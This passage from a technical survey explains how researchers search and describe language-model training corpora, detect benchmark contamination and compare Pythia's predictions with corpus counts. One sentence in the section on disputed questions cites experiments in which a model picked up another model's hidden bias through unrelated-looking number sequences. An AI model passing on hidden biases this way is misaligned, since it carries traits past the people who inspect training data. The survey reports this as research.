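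Later proofs seem to differ in how much they relied on existing ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that it connected old ones. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of an older one by Stepanov, but also credits new Fourier-analytic ideas and was astonished by some of Claude's suggestions. At least some of the methods therefore seem to have been missing from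 the older literature, although Alpöge's account doesn't fully separate Claude's ideas from the human ones.

### Where the views part

Both sides can agree that a different corpus would produce a different model, and that post-training matters. Their real disagreements come down to four questions that researchers can investigate:

- How far do counts from the corpus fix a model's predictions? The data view expects them to account for a large share, at least on ordinary text. Its critics expect the share to fall as prompts become less like anything in the corpus.
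- Are the counts causes? A model may do well on things that the corpus mentions often because of those mentions, or because frequently mentioned things are also easier to learn for some other reason.
- Can we trace abilities to documents? Someone might find the pages that taught a model a fact, but a skill such as mathematical reasoning may depend on small contributions from millions of documents, or on post-training.
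- Does reading the data reveal the cause of a strange behaviour? Gwern's examples suggest that it often does. On the other hand, Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which one model picked up another's hidden bias from number sequences that seemed to have nothing to do with it.

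## How to search a corpus of trillions of tokens

To answer any of these questions, an investigator has to count phrases in the corpus or find the documents that contain them. Reading the whole corpus for every query would be too slow. Even a fast drive that reads 6.7 gigabytes a second would take about seven minutes to get through 1.4 trillion tokens, and a study may need thousands of queries. Researchers therefore sort the corpus once, then look up phrases in the sorted version much like words in a dictionary.

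### Counting without reading the corpus

The usual tool is a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists all the positions, sorted alphabetically by suffix. For example, the sentence "Ann picked seven, Ben picked seven" has six tokens if we again treat each word as one token and ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end | Word before it |
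|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ann picked seven ben picked seven | (none) |
| 2 | 4 | ben picked seven | seven |
| 3 | 5 | picked seven | ben |
| 4 | 2 | picked seven ben picked seven | ann |
| 5 | 6 | seven | picked |
| 6 | 3 | seven ben picked seven | picked |

The suffix array is the second column: 1, 4, 5, 2, 6, 3. The computer doesn't need to store the third column, because it can look up the text at each position in the original sentence.

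Suppose we want to count "picked seven". All the suffixes that begin with this phrase are next to each other, so we only need to find the first and last. A binary search starts in the middle, at row 3, which matches. Rows 1 and 2 begin with "ann" and "ben", which come too early in the alphabet, so row 3 is the first match. The middle of the rows below it is row 5, which begins with "seven" and comes too late. The only row between them is row 4, which matches, so it is the last. The count is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2.

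The search saves nothing on six words, but each check halves the number of rows left, so finding each end among 1.4 trillion rows takes only about 41 checks. Dividing one count by another also gives a next-token share. "Picked seven" and "picked" each occur twice, so the share of "seven" after "picked" is 2/2, or 1.

### Indexes for real corpora

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four large open corpora with five trillion tokens in total. Their index uses seven bytes per token, two to store the token and five for a position in the suffix array. For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. The index stays on disk, and infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. The older method, a table of every n-gram and its count, would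 take 28 terabytes for five-token phrases alone. Liu and colleagues also used the counts to predict text.

Anyone who changes the corpus or the tokenizer has to build a new index. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) builds the index faster by using a graphics processor. It first sorts positions in the text by their opening tokens, then doubles the length it compares in each round. It doesn't have to reread the text, because the order of two long stretches follows from the ranks of their halves. Cascade indexed the Pile, a corpus of 238 billion tokens, in 37 minutes. On seven corpora it was 3.0 to 8.2 times faster than infini-gram's software. However, the text has to fit in the machine's memory, so Khan and Pandey's server could index at most about 420 billion tokens.

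*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saved space instead by using an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists use to search genomes. It stores the last column of the table above, which holds the word before each suffix, and searches from the end of the phrase. To count "Ben picked seven", the search starts with the rows that begin with "seven", which are rows 5 and 6. The word before is "picked" in both, so "picked seven" occurs twice. These are the first and second "picked" in the last column, so they correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "picked", which are rows 3 and 4. The words before those are "ben" and "ann", so "Ben picked seven" occurs once.

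The last column can replace the text, because following it backwards recovers every word. It compresses well, since the same few words tend to come before similar text. Infini-gram mini works on single bytes rather than words, and keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array.

The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas a full suffix array and its text take up about six times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that 75 machines could have done it in 19 hours. The text included the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. In a test on an 8.7-gigabyte file, they built the index 18 times faster than the best earlier software, with about a third of the memory. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of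 the developers, gives a later total of 83 terabytes.

Infini-gram mini's smaller index is slower to query. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Infini-gram mini also can't practically find documents that contain two separate phrases, so researchers who study co-occurrence still need infini-gram's larger index, which can.

### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

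*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds long word-for-word matches between an answer and the model's training data, so an investigator can check a whole answer without knowing which phrases to look up. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, including the post-training data. On 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds per answer.

The hard part is finding the longest match that begins at each word of the answer. For each word, OLMoTrace does a single search for all the text from that word to the end of the answer. The corpus will almost never contain that text, but the search still finds where it would fall in alphabetical order, and one of the two neighbouring rows must contain the longest match. In the table above, "Ben picked seven yesterday" would fall between rows 2 and 3. It shares three words with row 2 and none with row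 3, so the longest match is "Ben picked seven".

OLMoTrace then discards any match that lies inside a longer one and keeps the most distinctive of the rest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures distinctiveness by multiplying the corpus frequencies of a match's tokens, which favours long phrases with rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents higher for sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. In one example, OLMo solved a maths competition problem, and OLMoTrace found a line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data.

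Such a match doesn't prove that the document influenced the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. OLMoTrace compares the answer with the corpus but doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer. Common phrases also turn up in irrelevant documents. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the harm people can suffer through contact with trauma victims. OLMoTrace matched part of the model's list of symptoms to documents about nicotine and caffeine, perfectionism, and the mental health of doctors.

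A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the phrase from that document. To find out whether the document mattered, an investigator would have to remove it and retrain the model, or estimate its effect from the model's gradients, which Liu and colleagues consider too computationally intensive for trillions of tokens.

### Counting what a checkpoint has seen

An index of the whole corpus gives the same count for every checkpoint, although an early checkpoint has seen only a small part of the text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduces BatchSearch, a program that can count a term's appearances before any given checkpoint. It goes through the batches, the pieces of text that a model trains on in each step, in their original order and records each appearance of a listed term. It searched about two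 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. Researchers have to choose the terms in advance, because adding one requires another pass through the data.

BatchSearch also accounts for how training splits long documents into separate sequences, counting two names as co-occurring only if they appear in the same sequence. For a finished OLMo model, these counts were roughly 6% lower than counts based on whole documents, so whole-document counts are a good substitute at the end of training. Merullo and colleagues had to use whole-document counts for GPT-J because they couldn't reconstruct its batches.

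Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, adapted BatchSearch to study how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. For each checkpoint t and each pair of names e₁ and e₂, they calculated

log(countₜ(e₁) / countₜ(e₂))

The result is positive if the model has read the first name more often so far. France has 211.5 million mentions in the corpus and Brazil has 67.3 million, so a model that picks the more familiar name will get this question wrong. Researchers can use the counts for each checkpoint to test whether and when a model picks names this way.

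*TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for reading and changing training data by training step. A researcher can retrieve the text used in a single step, or all the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints. This helps when the loss suddenly jumps. The OLMo 2 team inspected the batches behind such jumps and found sequences full of repeated n-grams.

TokenSmith can also edit the tokens directly. Without this, a researcher who wants to change a few examples in a corpus of 500 billion tokens may have to retokenize all of it, which can take more than a day. In a test on a million documents, TokenSmith inserted a sentence in 100 places in under half a second. This makes it quick to prepare the altered corpus for a causal experiment, but retraining the model still takes as much compute as before.

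### What exact matching misses

Exact search counts only the string the investigator typed. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. "Olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times, but "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times and "olympic gold medallist", with the British spelling, another 22,506. A search for the first phrase alone would find less than 1% of these mentions.

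Searching for one name can undercount a country that has several, so Chan and colleagues had to add together the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.". A search can also overcount, because one name can refer to several people. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, searched the training corpus of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth. They were about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so BLOOM couldn't have learned from them that Elizabeth II died in 2022. Such errors can distort comparisons because they affect some names more than others. For example, "Georgia" is also the name of an American state, which inflates the country's count relative to Portugal's.

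Rewording also breaks matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short pieces that many documents share, and OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's. Translation leaves even less to match. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that a search for overlapping text can miss translated test questions that still raise a model's score.

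### Searching for similar text

The ROOTS search tool offers both exact and ranked search. For the ranked search, Piktus and colleagues cut BLOOM's 1.6 terabytes of training text into 2.2 billion snippets of up to 128 words and ranked them with BM25. A snippet can contain the query's words in any order, but it has to share some of them. The indexes take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the text itself. They used the tool to look into why BLOOM can complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech but not a less famous line from *Macbeth*, and found at least 47 sources for the speech and at least seven for the line. This fits the idea that repetition helps a model memorise, although two quotations are too few to establish it.

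SoftMatcha 2 can also replace words with similar ones. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. Trying every combination of substitutes would take too long, so it builds the phrase one word at a time and uses a suffix array to drop any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index, including the text, is 21.6 terabytes.

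SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It can also match phrases that mean different things. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", "olympics silver medalist" got a higher similarity score than "olympic gold medallist". Anyone counting mentions of gold medallists would have to remove the silver ones by hand.

InfiniSearch, released in November 2026, uses a language model to generate alternative search terms. For the question about vicarious trauma, the model generates terms such as "compassion fatigue" and "secondary traumatic stress". InfiniSearch combines the terms into queries, such as one for documents that contain both "compassion fatigue" and "emotional exhaustion", and runs them on an infini-gram index. Before retrieving documents, it counts the matches for each query, because a word such as "career" has millions.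 Two small models then rank the retrieved documents by relevance.

Ruckdeschel and colleagues ran InfiniSearch on a 22.4-terabyte index of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens. They split a paragraph of OLMo 2's answer about vicarious trauma into 11 claims, searched for each one, and ranked the results together with the documents OLMoTrace had found. OLMoTrace's best document ranked about 85th on average, and never higher than 46th. However, the comparison covers only one answer, and the ranking used InfiniSearch's own models. The ranking also measures relevance rather than influence, so OLMo 2 may have learned nothing from the top documents.

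Results on a standard collection of search questions are mixed. With the extra terms, the queries could reach 85% of the relevant documents, up from 70%. But after filtering, only 39% of the relevant documents were among the first 1,000 results, compared with 38% when BM25 used the same extra terms. The first stage of a typical search took 33 seconds on a collection of 33 billion tokens, while BM25 took 0.4 seconds. No public BM25 index covers a corpus as large as OLMo 2's, so InfiniSearch is useful mainly at that scale. Exact search is still better for counting, because its results don't depend on a language model's suggestions.

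### Test questions in the training text

Researchers can use these tools to check for benchmark contamination. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and it is contaminated if the questions are in the training text. A model may then score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check 24 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 questions from each. For every question, they took each 50-character stretch that starts at a new word and calculated the share that occurs in the corpus:

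η = stretches found / all stretches

They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%. Matching short stretches of text wouldn't work, because many short phrases are common. Vu, He and colleagues (2023) used *Koala*, an earlier search tool, to look up "plastic bags floating in the ocean", the correct answer to a test question about pollution. Across their corpora, "plastic bags" occurs about 187,000 times and the whole phrase ten times.

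The table shows the percentage of dirty questions in seven of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD | reading comprehension | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
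| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MBPP | short programs | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its 10% is three questions. They couldn't have appeared in the two older corpora. For SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage the questions are about, which may be online for other reasons. They also had a language model classify the dirty questions. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark.

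Developers usually try to remove test questions before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared sequences of eight tokens that gave more weight to rare ones. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset were contaminated. But a small share of documents can cover a much larger share of a test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA models, describes the removal of 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, that matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The Nemotron search also compared meanings to catch paraphrases.

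Exact search misses some contamination even when the wording is close. Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 questions against FineWeb-Edu. Exact search flagged 338, and SoftMatcha 2 flagged another 36, of which 29 were genuine contamination. One question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

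In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for text with a similar meaning, and had a language model judge the closest pairs. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. In contrast, Xu and colleagues' exact search flagged at most 1.4% of MBPP in any of their corpora.

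The definition of a semantic duplicate includes even items that pose a more general version of the task. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written for their own purposes. Some of these duplicates may therefore be ordinary examples of programming rather than leaked test questions.

To test whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When duplicates made up only four in every 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. This is good causal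 evidence that training on duplicates of some questions can also substantially raise scores on the others. However, the researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so this effect can't explain the model's original MuSR score.

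## How to describe what a corpus contains

Searching a corpus works only if investigators already know what to look for. Few people would think to search C4, a web corpus from 2019, for ten question marks in a row, but Elazar and colleagues found this string about nine million times when they ranked ten-token phrases by frequency. Researchers who don't know what to look for can read part of the corpus, count things in it, or use a neural network to sort every document into categories.

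### Reading a random sample

In *A Guide for Debugging LLM Training Data*, Wolfe advises developers to read their data by hand before they train anything, and to keep reading throughout the project. Readers don't have to choose categories in advance and can notice problems that nobody expected. Two people can check their judgements by labelling the same documents separately. But a hand-read sample usually misses rare things, such as the glitch token " practition".

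Suppose an investigator reads 10,000 random documents, hoping to see a type that makes up one document in a million. The chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Documents in Marin's collection average about 1,350 tokens, so reading 10,000 of them would take roughly 700 hours. For a 95% chance, the investigator would need about three million documents, or 24 years of reading without a break. But if the type were equally common in Marin's 18.71 billion documents, there would be about 18,700 examples of it. By comparison, Piktus and colleagues found at least 47 sources for the Hamlet speech that BLOOM can complete.

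Finding no examples of a type of document in the sample is weak evidence that the corpus has none. If 10,000 sampled documents include no examples, the 95% upper limit on the type's share is about 0.03%, which would still be 5.6 million documents in Marin's collection. Sampling works much better for more common types. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled web corpus from the company Essential AI, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. A type with a 0.5% share would appear about 50 times in a sample of the same size.

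For rare content, an investigator who knows the wording can use exact search. Otherwise, a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, can narrow down what to read. Suppose one document in a million is of the rare type, and a classifier recognises 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,000 documents per million, nearly all of them mistakes. Even so, 10,000 flagged documents would contain about nine of the rare type on average, compared with 0.01 in 10,000 random documents.

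### Counting sources, lengths and phrases

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) compares ten corpora, more than 35 terabytes in total, using sixteen analyses, many of them simple counts. Before it was published, hardly anyone had compared several large corpora on the same measures.

One analysis counted web domains. In C4, the New York Times website supplied the most documents and Google's patent site supplied the most tokens, but each accounted for less than 0.05% of the total. In mC4-en, a much larger English corpus, google.com alone supplied over 5% of the documents. These counts are exact, but they cover only the five of the ten corpora that had kept their documents' web addresses.

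A list of the biggest domains also leaves out most of the web. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) announces a crawl of 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, an average of about 64 pages per domain. Nobody can work out what a corpus is about from a list of millions of domain names.

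Document lengths and frequent phrases can reveal low-quality text. Elazar and colleagues expected the lengths to form a smooth curve, so they looked into the spikes. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a set of generated mathematics problems to that length. In C4, the spikes included pages from a phone-number lookup site, identical except for the number, and pages that shuffle the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. The most frequent phrases included leftover web-page code and standard notices from blogs. These counts find text that is odd in length or very repetitive, but they miss a badly written or false article of ordinary length.

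Elazar and colleagues also searched for personal information, using patterns that match the usual form of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). For each type in each corpus, they checked 100 random matches by hand and adjusted the count for the mistakes they found. The table shows the adjusted counts, with the share of correct matches in brackets.

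| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 364,000 (99%) | 533,000 (87%) | 70,000 (54%) |
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 796,000 (56%) |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| mC4-en | 201 million (92%) | 4 billion (66%) | 97.8 million (44%) |

A share of 44% based on 100 examples has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the estimated number of IP addresses in mC4-en could be off by a fifth. The check also covers only what the patterns matched, so it can't show how many addresses they missed, such as email addresses with "at" spelled out.

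### Finding duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from the text of each document and looks for hashes that occur more than once. Identical texts always have the same hash. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in the Pile were duplicates, though the Pile's developers had deliberately repeated some sources. The most common document in OSCAR, another web corpus, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times. Different texts can share a hash by chance, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different random seed and found that none of the more than seven billion counts changed.

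A single changed character produces a different hash, so this method misses near-duplicates. C4 had no exact duplicates left, but it still had the phone-number pages. The usual way to find near-duplicates is MinHash, which estimates the overlap between two documents:

J = n-grams in both documents / n-grams in either document

The program gives every n-gram a random-looking number and keeps the smallest one in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is J. Repeating this with different numberings gives a short fingerprint for each document, and comparing fingerprints is much faster than comparing texts.

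*Pretraining data curation*, an online tutorial, gives the settings for FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Each fingerprint has 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and the target is to remove documents that are at least 75% similar to one already kept. If two documents match whenever all eight numbers agree in at least one group, the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The probability of detecting a pair is about 5% for an overlap of 0.5, 77% for 0.75, and over 99.9% for 0.9. The method would therefore miss nearly a quarter of the pairs right at the 0.75 threshold.

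Large groups of near-duplicates can remain in published corpora. The company Zyphra found about a million near-identical pages in DCLM, all built from a template about whether a website is safe or a scam. Anyone who counts phrases in a corpus should therefore find out whether their copy dates from before or after the developers removed duplicates. If it dates from before, a phrase may have appeared in the model's training data far less often than the count suggests.

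### Labelling topic, format and quality

Wolfe recommends fastText, a very small type of classifier, for sorting pretraining-scale text. DCLM's developers trained one to recognise text that resembles chatbot conversations and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Researchers usually check a classifier on labelled documents that it didn't train on, but a good score doesn't show that the labels measure the right thing. Elazar and colleagues found that the share of documents with toxic language ranged from 1% to 16.5% across the corpora when they used a classifier, but the lowest share was 0.01% when they used a taxonomy.

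Large language models can apply more subtle labels, but running one on billions of documents costs too much. Researchers therefore have a large model label a sample, then train a small model to reproduce those labels. Wettig and colleagues chose 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They used one language model to label a million pages cheaply and a much larger one to produce better labels for 80,000 pages. They then trained classifiers with 140 million parameters on these labels and ran them on 200 billion tokens. Topic and format were nearly independent, so each label adds information the other lacks.

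Essential AI applied the same approach to 23.6 billion documents and 12 categories, including the reader's likely level of education and errors in extracting the text. Its 500-million-parameter classifier ran on 512 graphics processors for about a week, or 14 milliseconds of processor time per document. On a test of agreement between annotators, it came within 3% of the model it was trained to imitate, which is 64 times as large. A small model that imitates a larger one well will also reproduce the larger one's mistakes, so researchers need human labels too.

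Errors matter less for broad categories. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) treats a classifier's 19 subject labels as approximate and merges them into eight groups before estimating each group's share of the corpus. But broad categories can hide what an investigator wants to know. Wettig and colleagues put mathematics under "Science & Technology", so their labels can't show how much mathematics a corpus contains.

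Wettig and colleagues also found that "quality" filters partly select for topic and format. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores pages for educational value. They calculated which mix of topics and formats it keeps, then picked random pages in the same proportions and trained a model with one billion parameters on them. This model got 84% of the filter's average improvement on nine benchmarks. The same experiment with DCLM's filter got only 35%, so that filter seems to depend more on which pages it picks within each category.

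### Clustering documents

All these labels require someone to choose the categories first. Clustering instead groups documents by their embeddings. These are lists of numbers like the ones SoftMatcha 2 uses for words, but each list represents a whole document. The most common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each document to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its documents and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

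The clusters have no names, so someone has to read examples to learn what each contains. They tend to reflect only some kinds of similarity. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters and compared them with their own topic and format labels, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for format, and using 576 clusters made little difference. A tutorial about a camera and an angry review of it could therefore easily end up in the same cluster.

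*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes another check: whether documents in the same cluster are about equally hard for a model to predict. Their losses tended to be similar, while losses varied more between clusters. This suggests that the clusters reflect something about how models learn from the documents, as well as how people would sort them.

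### Marin's Datakit

Marin's Datakit combines most of these methods. The team used it to prepare the data for its latest large training run, for a 535-billion-parameter model that Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, calls the largest they have trained. Datakit started with the 152 datasets and 25.25 trillion tokens that Held describes. Many of the datasets overlap because they come from the same web crawls. Deduplication across the collection removed 2.33 billion documents, 12% of the total, but only 8% of the tokens, because the duplicates were shorter than average. A check for benchmark questions removed another 13.66 billion tokens.

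Datakit then sorts the documents into 40 topics and five quality bands. It assigns topics using 5,000 clusters of embeddings and a table that matches each cluster to a topic, both of which Marin (2026) released. A separate model scores each document's quality from its text and embedding. Held's team set separate cut-offs between the quality bands for code, prose and mathematics.

This gives 40 × 5 = 200 buckets. The team varied the buckets' proportions across its roughly 1,000 small training runs, then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions. The runs are causal evidence about how the mix affects small models, but there are only about five runs for each proportion in the formula. Wettig and colleagues, who chose their mixes in a similar way with 512 small models, warn that such predictions are noisy and may not hold for larger models.

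The buckets are also too broad to explain most individual answers, since an average one still holds about 80 million documents after deduplication.

Even a careful description of a corpus can go out of date. Held notes that one source of program code regularly removes files when their owners ask, so anyone who rebuilds the collection later will get slightly different data. The data mix also changed during the 535-billion-parameter run. Dial marks an update to the mix and a later second phase on the chart of training loss, so a single set of proportions doesn't describe the training data throughout the run.

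### Measuring stories in Dolma

Topic and quality labels capture little of how a text tells a story. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) measures this in Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its dataset, NarraDolma, contains about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents, and each passage has 12 scores. Five scores are about characters, such as how far the passage presents events from a character's point of view (focalization). Four are about setting, such as how firmly the passage places the reader in a particular time. The other three measure the number of events, how often neighbouring events are in a clear time order, and how often they are causally linked.

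One of the researchers rated 400 passages by hand, and two other people rated some of them again. Their agreement averaged 0.75 for characters and 0.69 for setting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Johnson and colleagues then had Google's Gemma model label 25,000 passages and trained two small classifiers, together called NarraBERT, to imitate its labels. On 200 passages set aside for testing, NarraBERT's agreement with the human ratings of characters and setting averaged 0.68, close to the agreement between people. But it ranged from 0.52 to 0.78 across the scores, so some scores are much less reliable than others.

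Most scores for characters are near the bottom of the scale, even though Johnson and colleagues picked passages that looked like stories. Dates and place names are much more common than a character's thoughts and feelings. Text from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, scores high on focalization and conflict but low on placing the reader in time. Wikipedia shows the opposite pattern. Text about crime and law has plenty of conflict but is rarely told from anyone's point of view.

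Knowing a passage's source, topic or format doesn't narrow down its scores much. Scores vary 96% as much within a typical source as in the whole dataset, 92% as much within a topic, and 89% as much within a format. Within Reddit, they vary even more than in the whole dataset. A developer who wants more stories with vivid settings would therefore have to select individual passages, because adding more Reddit would mainly add thoughts and feelings.

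NarraDolma can't show how much of Dolma consists of stories, because it contains a larger share of them than Dolma does. About three quarters of its passages come from those that an earlier classifier had rated as probably narrative. Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether these differences affect what models write. They suggest that the lack of creativity in chatbots' stories may come from the pretraining mix as well as post-training. To test this, researchers could train models on mixes with different narrative scores, give them the same post-training, and compare their stories.

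## How much of next-token prediction is already in the corpus counts

The first disputed question is how far corpus counts determine a model's predictions. The most direct test is to count how often each token followed a given context in the corpus, then check whether the model's probabilities match those relative frequencies.

### The distribution that training rewards

For a context c and a possible next token v, the empirical next-token distribution is

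p̂(v | c) = count(c followed by v) / count(c)

These are the next-token shares from the three-sentence corpus, where "seven" has a share of 2/3 after "number was". To see why training pushes a model towards them, consider a context that occurs n times. If the model gives token v the probability q(v | c), the context adds this much to the total loss:

−Σᵥ count(c followed by v) log q(v | c) = n [H(p̂) + D(p̂‖q)]

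The entropy of the shares, H(p̂), depends only on the corpus, so the model can lower its loss only by reducing D(p̂‖q), which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares. A model that could set its probabilities separately for every context would therefore reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing the shares in each one.

The formula resembles the one behind Nardo's argument from falling loss, but uses corpus shares instead of the process that generated the text. If a context occurs once, p̂ assigns a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. A model that fully minimised its training loss would reproduce its corpus. p̂ is undefined for a context that doesn't appear in the corpus, because the formula divides by zero.

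Researchers usually measure the gap between shares and model with the total variation distance:

TV(p̂, q) = ½ Σᵥ |p̂(v) − q(v)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose "seven" follows a context 70% of the time and "four" 30%, while the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6, "four" 0.35 and all other tokens together 0.05. The distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1, so a tenth of the model's probability would have to move to different tokens to match those frequencies.

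### How closely the Pythia models match the counts

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured this distance for Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, which Izzo searched with infini-gram's suffix arrays.

Izzo grouped contexts by length, from one token to 64, and by how often they occur, then drew similar numbers from each group where there were enough. The final sample has 83,963 contexts. A random sample would have been nearly useless because Pythia reads text in windows of 2,048 tokens, and only about 1% of the contexts in a window are shorter than 20 tokens. Longer contexts seldom occur twice, so a single next token almost always has a share of 1.

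For 20% of the sample, the model matched the corpus shares almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and more training. But Izzo deliberately balanced the sample, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that counts determine a fifth of a model's predictions on ordinary text.

Many of the other contexts are far from a match, with a noticeable cluster near the maximum distance of 1. The table compares the two extremes for the largest model. An entropy of 0 means certainty about the next token, and 4.45 is the entropy of an even choice among about 86 tokens.

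| | Closest 10% of contexts | All contexts | Furthest 10% of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Median number of occurrences | 22,009 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Mean entropy of the corpus shares | 0.003 | 1.59 | 0.19 |
| Mean entropy of the model's probabilities | 0.002 | 2.86 | 4.45 |

The closest matches are mostly boilerplate. One is a fragment of formatting code from scientific articles that ends with "supplementary-". It occurs 6.4 million times, and the same token nearly always follows it.

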